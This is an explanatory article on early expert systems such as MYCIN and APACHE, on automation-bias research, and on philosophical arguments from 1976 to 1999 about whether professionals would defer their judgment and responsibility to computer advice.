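# Expert Systems and the Fear That Professionals Would Defer Their Judgment to Machines

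## What expert systems were and how deference to them is measured

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University built two of the best-known early examples. DENDRAL, begun in the mid-1960s, helped chemists work out the structure of unknown organic compounds, and MYCIN, which grew out of it in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers, computer scientists and doctors warned that such programs, though meant only to advise, would in practice make the decisions, while the professionals using them stayed answerable for the results. The best-known form of the warning, by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, concerned APACHE, a system that predicts which intensive-care patients will die.

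### From a rule to a recommendation

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's developers first planned a monitor to check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and print warnings about bad ones. They soon saw that it would need an expert's knowledge of antibiotics and data from three separate Stanford computers. A consultant program that questioned the doctor at a terminal avoided the need to connect to those computers. The same chapter defines an expert system as a program that gives expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that can easily take in new knowledge.

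MYCIN had two main parts: a knowledge base, which held the rules, and an inference engine, which decided when to apply each one. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, gives one rule, RULE036, in both code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. By the end MYCIN had about 500 such rules.

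The engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that drew a conclusion about identity, including RULE036, and checked each rule's conditions one by one. If a condition was still unknown, establishing it became a new goal, and the engine retrieved the rules for that goal. It displayed a question on the doctor's screen only when it had no rules left to try.

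The .6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. If the doctor is sure of all three conditions, *Bacteroides* gets the full .6. If the doctor is sure of two but enters the third with a certainty of .8, the engine multiplies the lowest of the three values by the rule's own factor, which gives .48. When separate rules support the same conclusion, their factors combine into a higher one. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on how the MYCIN group handled doubtful evidence, gives the formula for two positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 - X), so .6 from one rule and .5 from another combine to .8. For one positive and one negative factor, the formula is (X + Y) divided by 1 minus the smaller of the two absolute values. A contrary rule of -.5 would then lower the .8 to .6. The group adopted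 this second formula around 1977 because, under the original method, a single contrary rule could lower a belief of .999 to .199, just below the .2 threshold for the program to treat a conclusion as known.

Van Melle writes that certainty factors such as .6 "are not conditional probabilities". A few came from published figures on how common a disease is. Most, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, combined probability with harms and benefits. For example, rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because that organism often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who accepted the advice therefore also accepted somebody else's view of which mistake would be worse. The exact values often made no difference to the recommended treatment. When two members of the group reran ten test cases in 1979 with every factor rounded to 0, .5 or 1, the list of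 suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three.

A statistical predictor gets its numbers from records of past cases. It can still look much like an expert system. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* shows that any conditional probability can be written as a rule: if the evidence is true, conclude the hypothesis with probability X. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with similar ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, and that 300 of them died there. A predictor would give the next such patient a 30% chance of dying in hospital. In practice, statisticians fit an equation to all the records at once. They use it to compute a prognostic score from a patient's measurements, then convert the score into a probability.

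Anyone can check that 30% by following the next few hundred patients who receive it, but no such count can confirm or refute the .6 in RULE036. On the other hand, a MYCIN user could type WHY at any question to see the rule that had prompted it, then type WHY again to see the goal behind that rule. A doctor who disagreed could therefore dispute a specific step in the reasoning. A fitted equation shows weights but no reasoning, and some later machine-learning systems show even less. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, call the predictions of some neural networks "inscrutable".

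The output differs as well. At the end of one sample consultation, MYCIN recommended 119 mg of gentamicin every eight hours for ten days. A probability of death doesn't specify what to do, so someone still has to decide what a 95% risk means for the patient's care. That may be the doctor or whoever wrote the hospital's policy.

### Advice, action and who answers

Both kinds of program are decision-support systems, a term for any program that gives professionals advice, warnings or predictions about a case. Most are open-loop. An open-loop system "recommends a course of action to a human user", who may or may not follow it, as Friedman and Kahn put it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A closed-loop system acts on its own output without a person's decision. Possible medical examples from Challen and colleagues are an insulin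 pump that runs on readings from a wearable sensor and a ventilator that adjusts itself to a patient's measurements.

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A person was formally in charge, but the system went ahead unless that person objected. The fear about expert systems is that an open-loop adviser can gradually come to work in much the same way, without any change to the program, because its users never reject its advice.

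In this debate, accountability means the duty to answer for a decision and give reasons for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum urged people to keep it "distinct from liability to compensate", the legal duty to pay for harm. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defends a no-fault scheme for the age of medical AI. Under such a scheme, an injured patient could receive money without anyone proving negligence, but the doctor would still owe that patient an account of why she followed the program. "The computer recommended it" may be true, and may even help her in court, but it doesn't explain why she thought the recommendation fitted this patient.

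### Three claims in one fear

The warning contains three claims: that individuals follow wrong advice, that institutions turn advice into a rule, and that professionals stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Any one could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Experiments on individual judgment cannot settle whether institutions make professionals defer to programs. A doctor may be sure that a program is wrong but comply because the hospital requires it, and a psychologist who tested her would find no undue trust in computers. The evidence has to come from policies, payment rules and records. The claim would be stronger if an insurer refused to pay below a certain score, if staff had to justify departing from the advice but never following it, or if patients just above and just below a cut-off received sharply different care. It would be weaker if patients with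 the same score received different treatment for reasons their doctors wrote down, and if doctors who rejected the advice faced no penalty.

The claim about ownership of the decision is harder to test, because much of the evidence is self-reported. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people psychologically from the consequences of their actions, and that users may give up their sense of responsibility because the automation seems to be in charge. Her examples come mostly from weapons, where physical distance also contributes to the effect. More direct evidence comes from a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Yet when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, performance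 did not change significantly. Cummings reports a later experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who had to justify their performance did make fewer errors. So feeling accountable goes along with checking, but it is less clear that an employer can produce the feeling by demanding it. It would be evidence that the fear is misplaced if professionals who had used a system for years still checked it and gave their own reasons for their decisions.

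Researchers have studied the remaining claim, that individuals follow wrong advice, far more than the other two, and they have developed a vocabulary for it.

### Errors that come from the aid

Deference means adopting a system's output in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the output is right. It can be sensible, as when a junior doctor may help her patients by deferring to a better-informed program. Automation bias is the harmful tendency to accept automated advice without adequately checking it, so that the user repeats the system's errors. Cummings credits the idea to a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose research began with pilots and cockpit automation. Medical researchers took up the term later. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) found that most studies show better overall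 performance with decision support, but that researchers often overlook the new errors it can introduce.

Those errors take two forms. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug on a program's recommendation. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the system gave no prompt, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared.

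An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a response. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Those students knew that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, of which students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

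But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid made them more accurate in general but much less accurate where it failed, so people can quote the experiment to praise the system or to condemn it. Secondary accounts can also overstate the deference. Cummings cites a 1999 publication by Skitka's group, on what appears to be the same experiment, for the finding that 39 of 40 subjects "almost always followed incorrect automated directives". Nearly every subject did follow at least one incorrect directive, but the average in the NASA report is about two in three.

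Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. This links the claim about individual error to the claim about ownership, though the correlation cannot show which came first. In a second experiment in the same report, neither adding a second crew member nor telling participants to verify every directive reduced the errors. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were students doing a simple task, with no patient or career at stake. Still, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the wider research, reports that slack monitoring of automated systems occurs in both experts and novices and that simple practice does not fix it.

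### Why agreement is not enough

Skitka could detect the effect of the aid because one group worked without it. Outside the laboratory, an investigator often has only the program's advice and the doctor's final decision, which usually match. This is weak evidence of deference, because a competent program and a competent doctor would agree most of the time even if the doctor never saw the advice.

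The most direct remedy is to record the doctor's judgment before the advice appears and again afterwards. If the judgment changes, the advice may have caused the change. When a user gives up a correct judgment for the system's wrong one, this is called a negative consultation. Some researchers define automation bias in this way. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of radiography, uses the term for a change of mind to a less correct answer because of the computer. In an override, by contrast, the user rejects the system's advice or alert.

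An invented example shows how much the measured rate of deference depends on the choice of denominator. A doctor records a diagnosis in 100 cases, sees a program's advice, and then records a final diagnosis. The advice is wrong in 20 cases. In 15 of those, the doctor's first diagnosis was right, but she switches to the program's wrong answer in 6 of them. In the other 5, her first diagnosis was the same wrong diagnosis as the program's. The table shows what happened in the remaining 80 cases.

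| Program's advice | Doctor's first diagnosis | Cases | Switches to the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same error | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 18 | 81 |

The doctor's final answer matches the program's in 83 cases, but this overstates her deference, because in 65 of them she had the same answer before she saw the advice. The program changes her mind in the other 18. Twelve of those changes are improvements, and her accuracy rises from 75% to 81%.

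The six negative consultations are 6% of all consultations, but 40% of the 15 cases in which a correct judgment was at risk, the only cases in which she could have made this error. The 6% measures how much harm the program does in this practice, but the fear is about how well the doctor defends a sound judgment against bad advice, which the 40% measures. A high override rate is evidence against deference, but it is not evidence of good judgment. She rejects the advice 17 times, and the program was right in 8 of those cases.

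Recording a first judgment may change the behaviour under study, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it harder than people who see the advice first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 lay participants in Spain judged the guilt of defendants with erroneous computer support. The researchers predicted that those who judged first would comply with it less. If so, a before-and-after study will understate deference in a clinic where the score is already on the screen when the doctor walks in. A comparison group with no advice, as in Skitka's experiment or in the drug-ordering study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, avoids that problem, but researchers can then only compare averages and cannot identify which doctor gave up which correct answer. Some people also change their minds on a second look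 without advice, so the strongest design would include a group that reconsiders without any.

The number of negative consultations also depends on how often the program is wrong. Experimenters plant many errors because otherwise they would have almost nothing to count. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying to practice the figures from one mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. If the program in the invented example erred in 2 cases out of 100 instead of 20, and the doctor's habits stayed the same, negative consultations would fall from 6 per 100 to fewer than 1. She would still give way in 40% of the cases that tested her. Her habits might change, though, because users have little reason to keep checking a program that is almost always right.

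## The arguments about handing decisions to computers, 1976 to 1999

Most of the philosophical warnings about computer advice came before the experiments on automation bias. Some writers predicted how people would behave around computers, which experiments can test. Others held that people should make certain decisions themselves, however good the program is, and no measurement of deference could refute that. Several writers made both kinds of claim in the same work.

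### Decisions that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that imitated one side of a typed conversation. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he recalls that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some practising psychiatrists also shocked him. One group wrote that such a system could handle several hundred patients an hour, and described the human therapist as an information processor with a set of decision rules.

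Weizenbaum thought that a therapist had to enter into the patient's experience of a problem and come to understand it through empathy. He extended the point to other kinds of decision, in passages that Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes from later in the book. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer reaches its decisions by calculation alone.
2. Some tasks, such as deciding a court case or judging a psychiatric patient, demand wisdom.
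3. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
4. Therefore people ought not to give computers those tasks.

He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only on "bases no human being should be willing to accept", so evidence of accuracy would not have changed his mind. It is less clear how long he meant the ban to last. In this passage he bases it on the fact that we do not "now" know how to make computers wise, but in the introduction he reserves some acts of thought for humans however intelligent machines become. A permanent ban needs a further reason, and he seems to have found it in a distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of the book, he regarded deciding as computation that could eventually be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgment, which also involves things like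 emotion.

The psychiatrists he quoted would have rejected this distinction, since they thought a therapist's judgment was itself a matter of rules. MYCIN's developers had some success in writing down specialists' knowledge as rules. The dispute is over whether such rules leave out anything essential. Even if Weizenbaum was right that they do, a doctor who reads MYCIN's advice and then makes up her own mind has not given the task to a computer. His argument explains why it would be wrong for her to stop judging for herself, but it gives no reason to expect her to stop.

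The philosopher James Moor was more willing to let computers decide. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) treated the matter as largely empirical, hoping to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia." He considered computers as full decision makers on questions of human welfare, not only as consultants. He argued that neither people nor computers are automatically better at making decisions, and that only evidence can show which is better at a particular kind. Competence is not enough, though, because a competent decision maker can still have bad effects on the people around it. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* quotes the two questions he wanted people to ask. The first is what the computer is competent to do and how anyone has demonstrated it. The second is why, given our basic goals and values, a computer would be better than a person in this situation.

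Moor made one exception to deciding case by case. He wanted to deny computers any power over basic goals and values, including the priorities among them, because we want computers to work for our ends, and a computer with the power to set those ends would no longer simply be working for them. This conclusion does not depend on whether professionals defer to programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also predicted that human responsibility and moral agency would erode if people used computer decision makers without establishing the computers' competence and the reasons for using them.

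A later paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody can enforce this exception, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. MYCIN's certainty factors are a good example because they have a weighting of harms built in. Moor could answer that a person chose the weighting and the computer only applied it, but the doctor at the terminal might not know it was there. Moor's exception is easier to apply to a program that gives only a probability of death and leaves the choice of treatment open.

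### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum's other argument concerned programs that their makers no longer understood. He made it first in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) and later gave the subject a chapter in the 1976 book. He exempted DENDRAL, the chemistry program, and Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, because their knowledge came from explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab's answer is wrong must disagree with a specific piece of mathematics and can identify it.

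His targets were large government and military systems, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. From this he reasoned:

1. No single person or small team understands how such a system works.
2. People cannot change it much without breaking it, and they depend on it too heavily to abandon it.
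3. Someone who cannot discover the grounds for a result has no basis for challenging it.
4. Therefore the policy makers who use the system have given up their decisions to it, and nobody is responsible for the results.

The last step of Weizenbaum's argument is the weakest. Policy makers who cannot explain a particular result still chose to install the system and keep using it, and they can answer for that choice. The claim that officials had abdicated their responsibility is about their behaviour, and Weizenbaum mostly asserted it. He gave examples of the systems but no study of what officials did with their output. His premises about complexity describe the programs and could be true even if officials ignored every result.

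Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argued that people who use the output of a large, complex system must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its results uncritically. Doing the work themselves would defeat the purpose of having the system, so they end up trusting it without justification. She also pointed out that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. Booking clerks may easily understand an airline reservation system that baffles the analysts who have to modify it.

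People can also check a program by comparing its past predictions with what happened, an option Rosenberg's dilemma leaves out. A good record would give doctors a reason to rely on a risk score that nobody on the staff could explain. They still would not know why a particular patient's risk is high, so the record would address only part of Weizenbaum's complaint. That complaint applies less to MYCIN, with its WHY command, than to statistical predictors and neural networks.

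A military disaster in 1988 resembled what Weizenbaum feared. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a defence system that could automatically track and target aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they lacked. An officer on one of those ships later said they had called the cruiser "Robocruiser". As in a negative consultation, the captains had a correct judgment but deferred to a wrong one, though they deferred to another crew with an impressive computer rather than to advice on their own screens.

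### Who answers for the error

The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1989 that when a computer contributes to a bad decision, people forget that somebody is still responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that computers had taken over tasks for which people used to be responsible, including responsibility for any harm, so the responsibility seems to pass to the computer with the task. But Ladd thought it "anthropomorphic nonsense" to call a technological or social system morally responsible. It follows that people only imagine they have delegated their responsibility. Several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and some of them may be only distantly involved.

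Ladd's conclusion about who is responsible does not depend on whether anyone defers to a computer. Doctors are responsible for their patients whether they reject all computer advice or always follow it. Whether doctors actually have the illusion is a separate, psychological question, which corresponds to the claim that professionals stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Ladd thought computers were better suited to fast, accurate work over long, unbroken periods, and people to situations prone to surprises. Where an error could be disastrous, he wanted people to remain able to intervene and take back control.

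Helen Nissenbaum's 1994 work helps explain why people might fail to correct the illusion even after something has gone wrong. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, in which a person is at fault if her action caused the harm and she acted intentionally or negligently. With a computer system, the negligent person may be a programmer, while the user's action leads directly to the harm. The computer is often the most immediate cause, and people readily attribute intentions to it, so it can appear to meet both conditions. Once they have blamed it, they have little reason to look for a human mistake. Accountability can therefore disappear even when several people were at fault.

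Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: blaming the computer, excusing software bugs as inevitable, letting companies own software without being liable for it, and the "problem of many hands". The last is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people have contributed to a system.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how such barriers can combine. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. One operator's mistake was close to the opposite of deference. She testified that she had become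 used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them.

Nissenbaum predicted that people would blame computers after harm occurred, even if they had not deferred to them beforehand. A doctor might weigh a program's advice carefully, reach the wrong conclusion and still blame the computer. Nissenbaum wanted investigators to assume that someone is accountable unless careful inquiry shows otherwise. She also recommended strict liability for defective consumer software and for software with a great effect on society. Under strict liability, a maker must pay for harm even without proof of fault.

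In a 1985 paper, Randolph Miller, Kenneth Schaffner and Alan Meisel examined the ethical and legal duties of doctors who use advisory programs. They held that the doctor remained responsible for the patient's care, and so for judging whether a program was suitable and whether to accept its advice. They also considered whether a court would treat a faulty program as a product, which could bring strict liability, or as part of a professional service, for which an injured patient would normally have to prove negligence. The doctor's duty, as they described it, did not depend on what doctors did in practice, and the fear was that doctors would fail to carry it out.

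The philosopher John Snapper focused on a harder case, in which a well-designed program works properly and still makes an error. In 1985 he argued that a computer could make deliberate choices but could not have the appropriate attitude towards them, such as regret. Drawing on Aristotle, he concluded that its decisions were not voluntary, so it could not be morally responsible for them. In *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (Snapper, 1997), he instead proposed treating the computer as responsible for certain kinds of error. He argued on practical grounds that if society spread responsibility more widely, doctors would make more use of helpful programs and patients would benefit.

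The two positions are compatible if the later one is about a useful way to assign responsibility and the earlier one is about what a computer is. But Snapper's proposal could encourage what Nissenbaum warned about. A doctor and a software company could each point to the computer's official share of the responsibility, although a computer cannot explain itself to a patient as a person can. Rosenberg had already remarked that it was unclear what a computer's responsibility could mean to the people its decisions affected. The proposal would do the most good where fear of blame keeps doctors from using a program that is better than they are, and the most harm where doctors already rely on the program too much.

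Other writers tried to divide the duties among the people involved. Deborah Johnson and John Mulvey (1995) considered decision systems in general, including those that managers commission from outside experts. They observed that users expect designers to accept responsibility for disasters, while designers complain that they cannot control how people use their systems. Because clients seek designers' expertise to make better decisions, Johnson and Mulvey compared the relationship to a fiduciary one, in which one party relies on another's expertise and trusts that party to act in its interest. On this model, designers and clients should share decisions and make clear what each can expect of the other. Like the duties of doctors, these obligations would apply even if every manager checked every result.

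Cass (1996) made a similar division for expert systems, and her account is relevant to institutions that turn advice into a rule. She held that a person is morally responsible for an action if she causes it and acts knowingly and voluntarily. Everyone who designs, builds or uses an expert system helps to cause the result, so their responsibility depends mainly on what they know and how freely they act. The specialist who supplies the knowledge must state its limits, and should refuse to take part if the likely problems are too great. The manager must make sure people can report problems. A user who is new to the subject must use the program's help and explanations, but an expert user should be able to evaluate the advice critically.

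According to Cass, two things can reduce the expert user's responsibility. If she lacks information about the case, she does not act fully knowingly. If her employer requires her to follow the program whatever she thinks, she does not act fully voluntarily, and the responsibility she loses should fall largely on whoever wrote the policy. In practice, few policies are absolute. A hospital that asks for a written reason before an override puts some pressure on its doctors, but much less than a hospital that dismisses them for it. Even a doctor under heavy pressure can usually tell the patient that she disagrees.

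### The case for deferring

These arguments assume that giving up one's own judgment is a loss, which the psychologist Paul Meehl had given reasons to doubt before expert systems existed. In a 1954 book he compared clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs the information about a case in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the much larger body of research available by 1989 and found that the formulas usually matched or beat the experts. A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas an expert's judgment can vary with tiredness or with the last case she saw. Experts also often don't learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct their mistakes.

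The argument for deference adds to these findings the ethical premise that a professional should use the most accurate prediction available, because her errors harm the people she serves. If a formula is more accurate than she is, overriding it will harm them on average, so she should usually follow it.

When a prediction has only two possible answers, a doctor who overrides a formula improves the results only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. Suppose that a doctor and a formula each predict whether each of 1,000 patients will return to hospital within a month, and that the formula is right for 800 of them and the doctor for 700. They disagree about 300 patients. One of them must be right each time, so the formula is right for 200 of these patients and the doctor for 100. If she insists on her own answer whenever they disagree, she makes 100 more mistakes than if she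 had followed the formula throughout. If she overrides it for only 60 of the 300, but has no special skill in choosing which, she will be right for about 20 and wrong for about 40, so she still makes about 20 extra mistakes.

An expert is sometimes right to overrule a formula. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a certain evening. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts find too many such exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they tend to be wrong to do so more often than not.

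The success of statistical formulas is strong evidence about prediction, but it does not support deferring to every program. The formulas came from records of past cases, and researchers had tested them against outcomes. Most of MYCIN's certainty factors came from specialists' opinions, so the formulas' success gives no direct reason to trust those factors. A formula can also fail when a hospital begins to treat patients unlike those in the original records. Someone also has to decide what to do about a prediction, however accurate it is.

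The evidence is enough to answer Moor's question about competence, but it does not weaken Weizenbaum's argument about judgment, because he had already conceded that computers might be right. The two sides disagree about whether the way somebody reaches a decision matters apart from its results. Weizenbaum's view is more plausible for a criminal sentence, where a defendant may want a judge who understands what prison means. For a choice of antibiotic, most patients would presumably prefer the method that cures more people. Anyone who sides with Weizenbaum here has to accept that some patients will do worse as a result.

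### Overriding a decision and reviewing a system

In 1999, Arthur Kuflik looked for a position that let people rely on computers without deferring to them completely. He distinguished six senses of responsibility. A computer can be responsible in two of them, as the cause of something or as the thing that performs a function. The other four are moral accountability, the duties of a role, the praise in calling someone "a responsible person", and the responsibility to oversee others. Kuflik then asked how much work accountable people could responsibly hand to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that people should never give up oversight altogether, because computers are fallible and can make gross errors.

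People can oversee a computer by having the power to override it in each case, or the power to review its performance periodically and change how it is used. Kuflik compared periodic review with how people already deal with human experts such as doctors. A patient who takes prescribed tablets without checking the pharmacology keeps her autonomy as long as she can look back after a few months and find another doctor if she is getting worse.

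The distinction removes much of the conflict between the warnings and the case for deference. A hospital could ask its doctors to follow a well-tested formula in ordinary cases while a committee compared the formula's predictions with the outcomes every few months. The doctors would make fewer unnecessary exceptions, and people would still control the system. But periodic review is slow and can overlook small groups. Suppose a formula is right for 80% of patients, but then a new group arrives who make up 2% of admissions, and it is right for only 40% of them. Overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so a committee that looks only at the total will probably miss the problem, though a doctor who treats one of those patients might notice it at once. Review also comes too late for a patient who has already died, so Ladd's demand for a power to intervene remains reasonable where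 one error could be fatal.

Kuflik's position is about what responsible people should do, so it would hold even if nobody deferred too much. Whether it would protect patients depends on how doctors behave, and on whether somebody carries out the reviews and is willing to act on them. If Weizenbaum was right that organisations become unable to change or abandon their largest systems, a committee could discover that a program was failing and still have no practical way to stop using it.

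## APACHE and Friedman and Kahn's warning

APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, measures how ill patients are when they arrive in intensive care. This helps hospitals judge whether a unit that loses 30% of its patients is giving poor care or just admitting sicker people than a unit that loses 15%. William Knaus and three colleagues presented the second version in *APACHE II* (1985), with results from 5,815 intensive-care admissions at 13 hospitals. They proposed using it to classify patients by severity of illness and to help researchers compare treatments. Seven years later, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn used APACHE as their example of a program that could end up deciding when doctors turn off life support.

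### How APACHE II computes a risk

An APACHE II score runs from 0 to 71. Up to 60 points come from 12 routine measurements: temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood acidity, sodium, potassium, creatinine (a sign of kidney function), proportion of red cells in the blood, white-cell count and level of consciousness. Staff use the worst value of each from the first 24 hours, and values further from normal earn more points. Age adds up to 6 points, and severe long-term illness, such as cirrhosis or kidney failure that requires dialysis, adds up to 5.

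A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has pneumonia and no long-term illness. The Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* gives her 3 points for a temperature of 39.5°C, 2 for low blood pressure, 2 for a heart rate of 120, 3 for taking 40 breaths a minute, 3 for low blood oxygen and 2 for raised creatinine. She gets another 5 because her level of consciousness is 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert. Her age adds 5 more, for a total of 25.

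An equation, which MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* reproduces, converts the score into a risk of dying in hospital:

log-odds of death = -3.517 + (0.146 × score) + 0.603 if the patient has had emergency surgery + a weight for the diagnosis

This patient has had no surgery, and Medical Algorithms' *computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with apache ii* lists a weight of 0 for respiratory failure caused by infection. Her log-odds are therefore -3.517 + 0.146 × 25 = 0.133. Raising the constant e to that power gives odds of about 1.14 to 1, and dividing 1.14 by 2.14 gives a risk of death of about 53%.

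The diagnosis can matter more than the score. CCMDB's *APACHE II DX categories* lists a weight of -3.353 for a drug overdose. A patient with the same 25 points after an overdose would have about a 4% risk of death, presumably because many such patients recover once the drug wears off. A doctor could badly misjudge the danger by looking only at the score, or by relying on a risk computed from the wrong diagnosis.

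Such equations are commonly judged by how often they rank patients correctly. Given one patient who died and one who survived, APACHE II assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* reports this figure and notes an important weakness: the developers had no separate test group, so they checked the equation on the same patients they had used to build it. The original APACHE did about as well but needed 34 measurements.

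For APACHE III, published in 1991, Knaus's group collected data on 17,440 adult admissions at 40 American hospitals. Fourteen hospitals volunteered, and the researchers chose the other 26 at random to represent the country. The new equation also accounted for where the patient had been treated immediately before intensive care. *Daily prognostic estimates for critically ill adults in intensive care units* (1994) used the same admissions to develop equations that update each patient's risk every day. These equations moved APACHE from comparing groups towards forecasting for individuals, the use that worried Friedman and Kahn.

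### A group's risk and one patient's care

Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues (1991), in *Severity of illness*, show how hospitals used APACHE II in its early years. They calculated the risk of death for each of 613 patients treated in a surgical intensive-care unit at the Cleveland Clinic in 1987 and 1988. These risks added up to about 140 expected deaths, and 96 patients died. The ratio of actual to expected deaths, 0.68, suggested that the unit was doing well.

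The ratio depended partly on human judgment about the inputs. Many patients arrived sedated after surgery, and under a strict reading of the coma scale they would have been scored as deeply unconscious. That could have added 12 points to a patient's score, enough to multiply the computed odds of death almost sixfold. It would also have made the unit's results look even better. Lockrem and colleagues instead estimated how alert each patient would have been without the drugs.

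The table groups their results by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 451 | 52.0 | 21 |
| 30% to 59% | 107 | 45.2 | 37 |
| 60% to 89% | 41 | 29.3 | 26 |
| 90% or more | 14 | 13.1 | 12 |

The equation predicted the number of deaths most accurately among the 14 sickest patients, where it was off by only about one. But two of those patients left hospital alive. If the clinic had withdrawn treatment from everyone with a predicted risk of 90% or more, both would probably have died. Lockrem and colleagues wrote that an individual's predicted risk was "not particularly useful", although they recommended the system for reviewing the quality of care.

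A risk estimate based on other patients can still inform a judgment about one patient. Doctors' own forecasts also come from experience with other patients, and a patient with a 90% risk is clearly in more danger than one with a 10% risk. But the number depends on which records and which equation produced it. Lemeshow, Klar and Teres, in *Outcome prediction for individual intensive care patients*, found that models with similar predictions for groups could give considerably different predictions for the same patient, so a patient might fall above a cut-off on one model and below it on another. The equations can also be less accurate in new settings. When Beck, Taylor and colleagues applied APACHE II and III to 1,144 patients in a British unit, more of them died than either system had predicted, the reverse of the Cleveland result.

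The Institute of Medicine's *Approaching Death* (1997) observes that a model based on one moment, often the first day, misses later changes that doctors rely on to make decisions. The first-day estimate for the woman with pneumonia stays at a 53% risk whether she then improves or her kidneys fail. The daily equations address this, but they still predict only death, which the same book describes as the easiest outcome to model. A patient may care just as much about whether she will be able to live at home.

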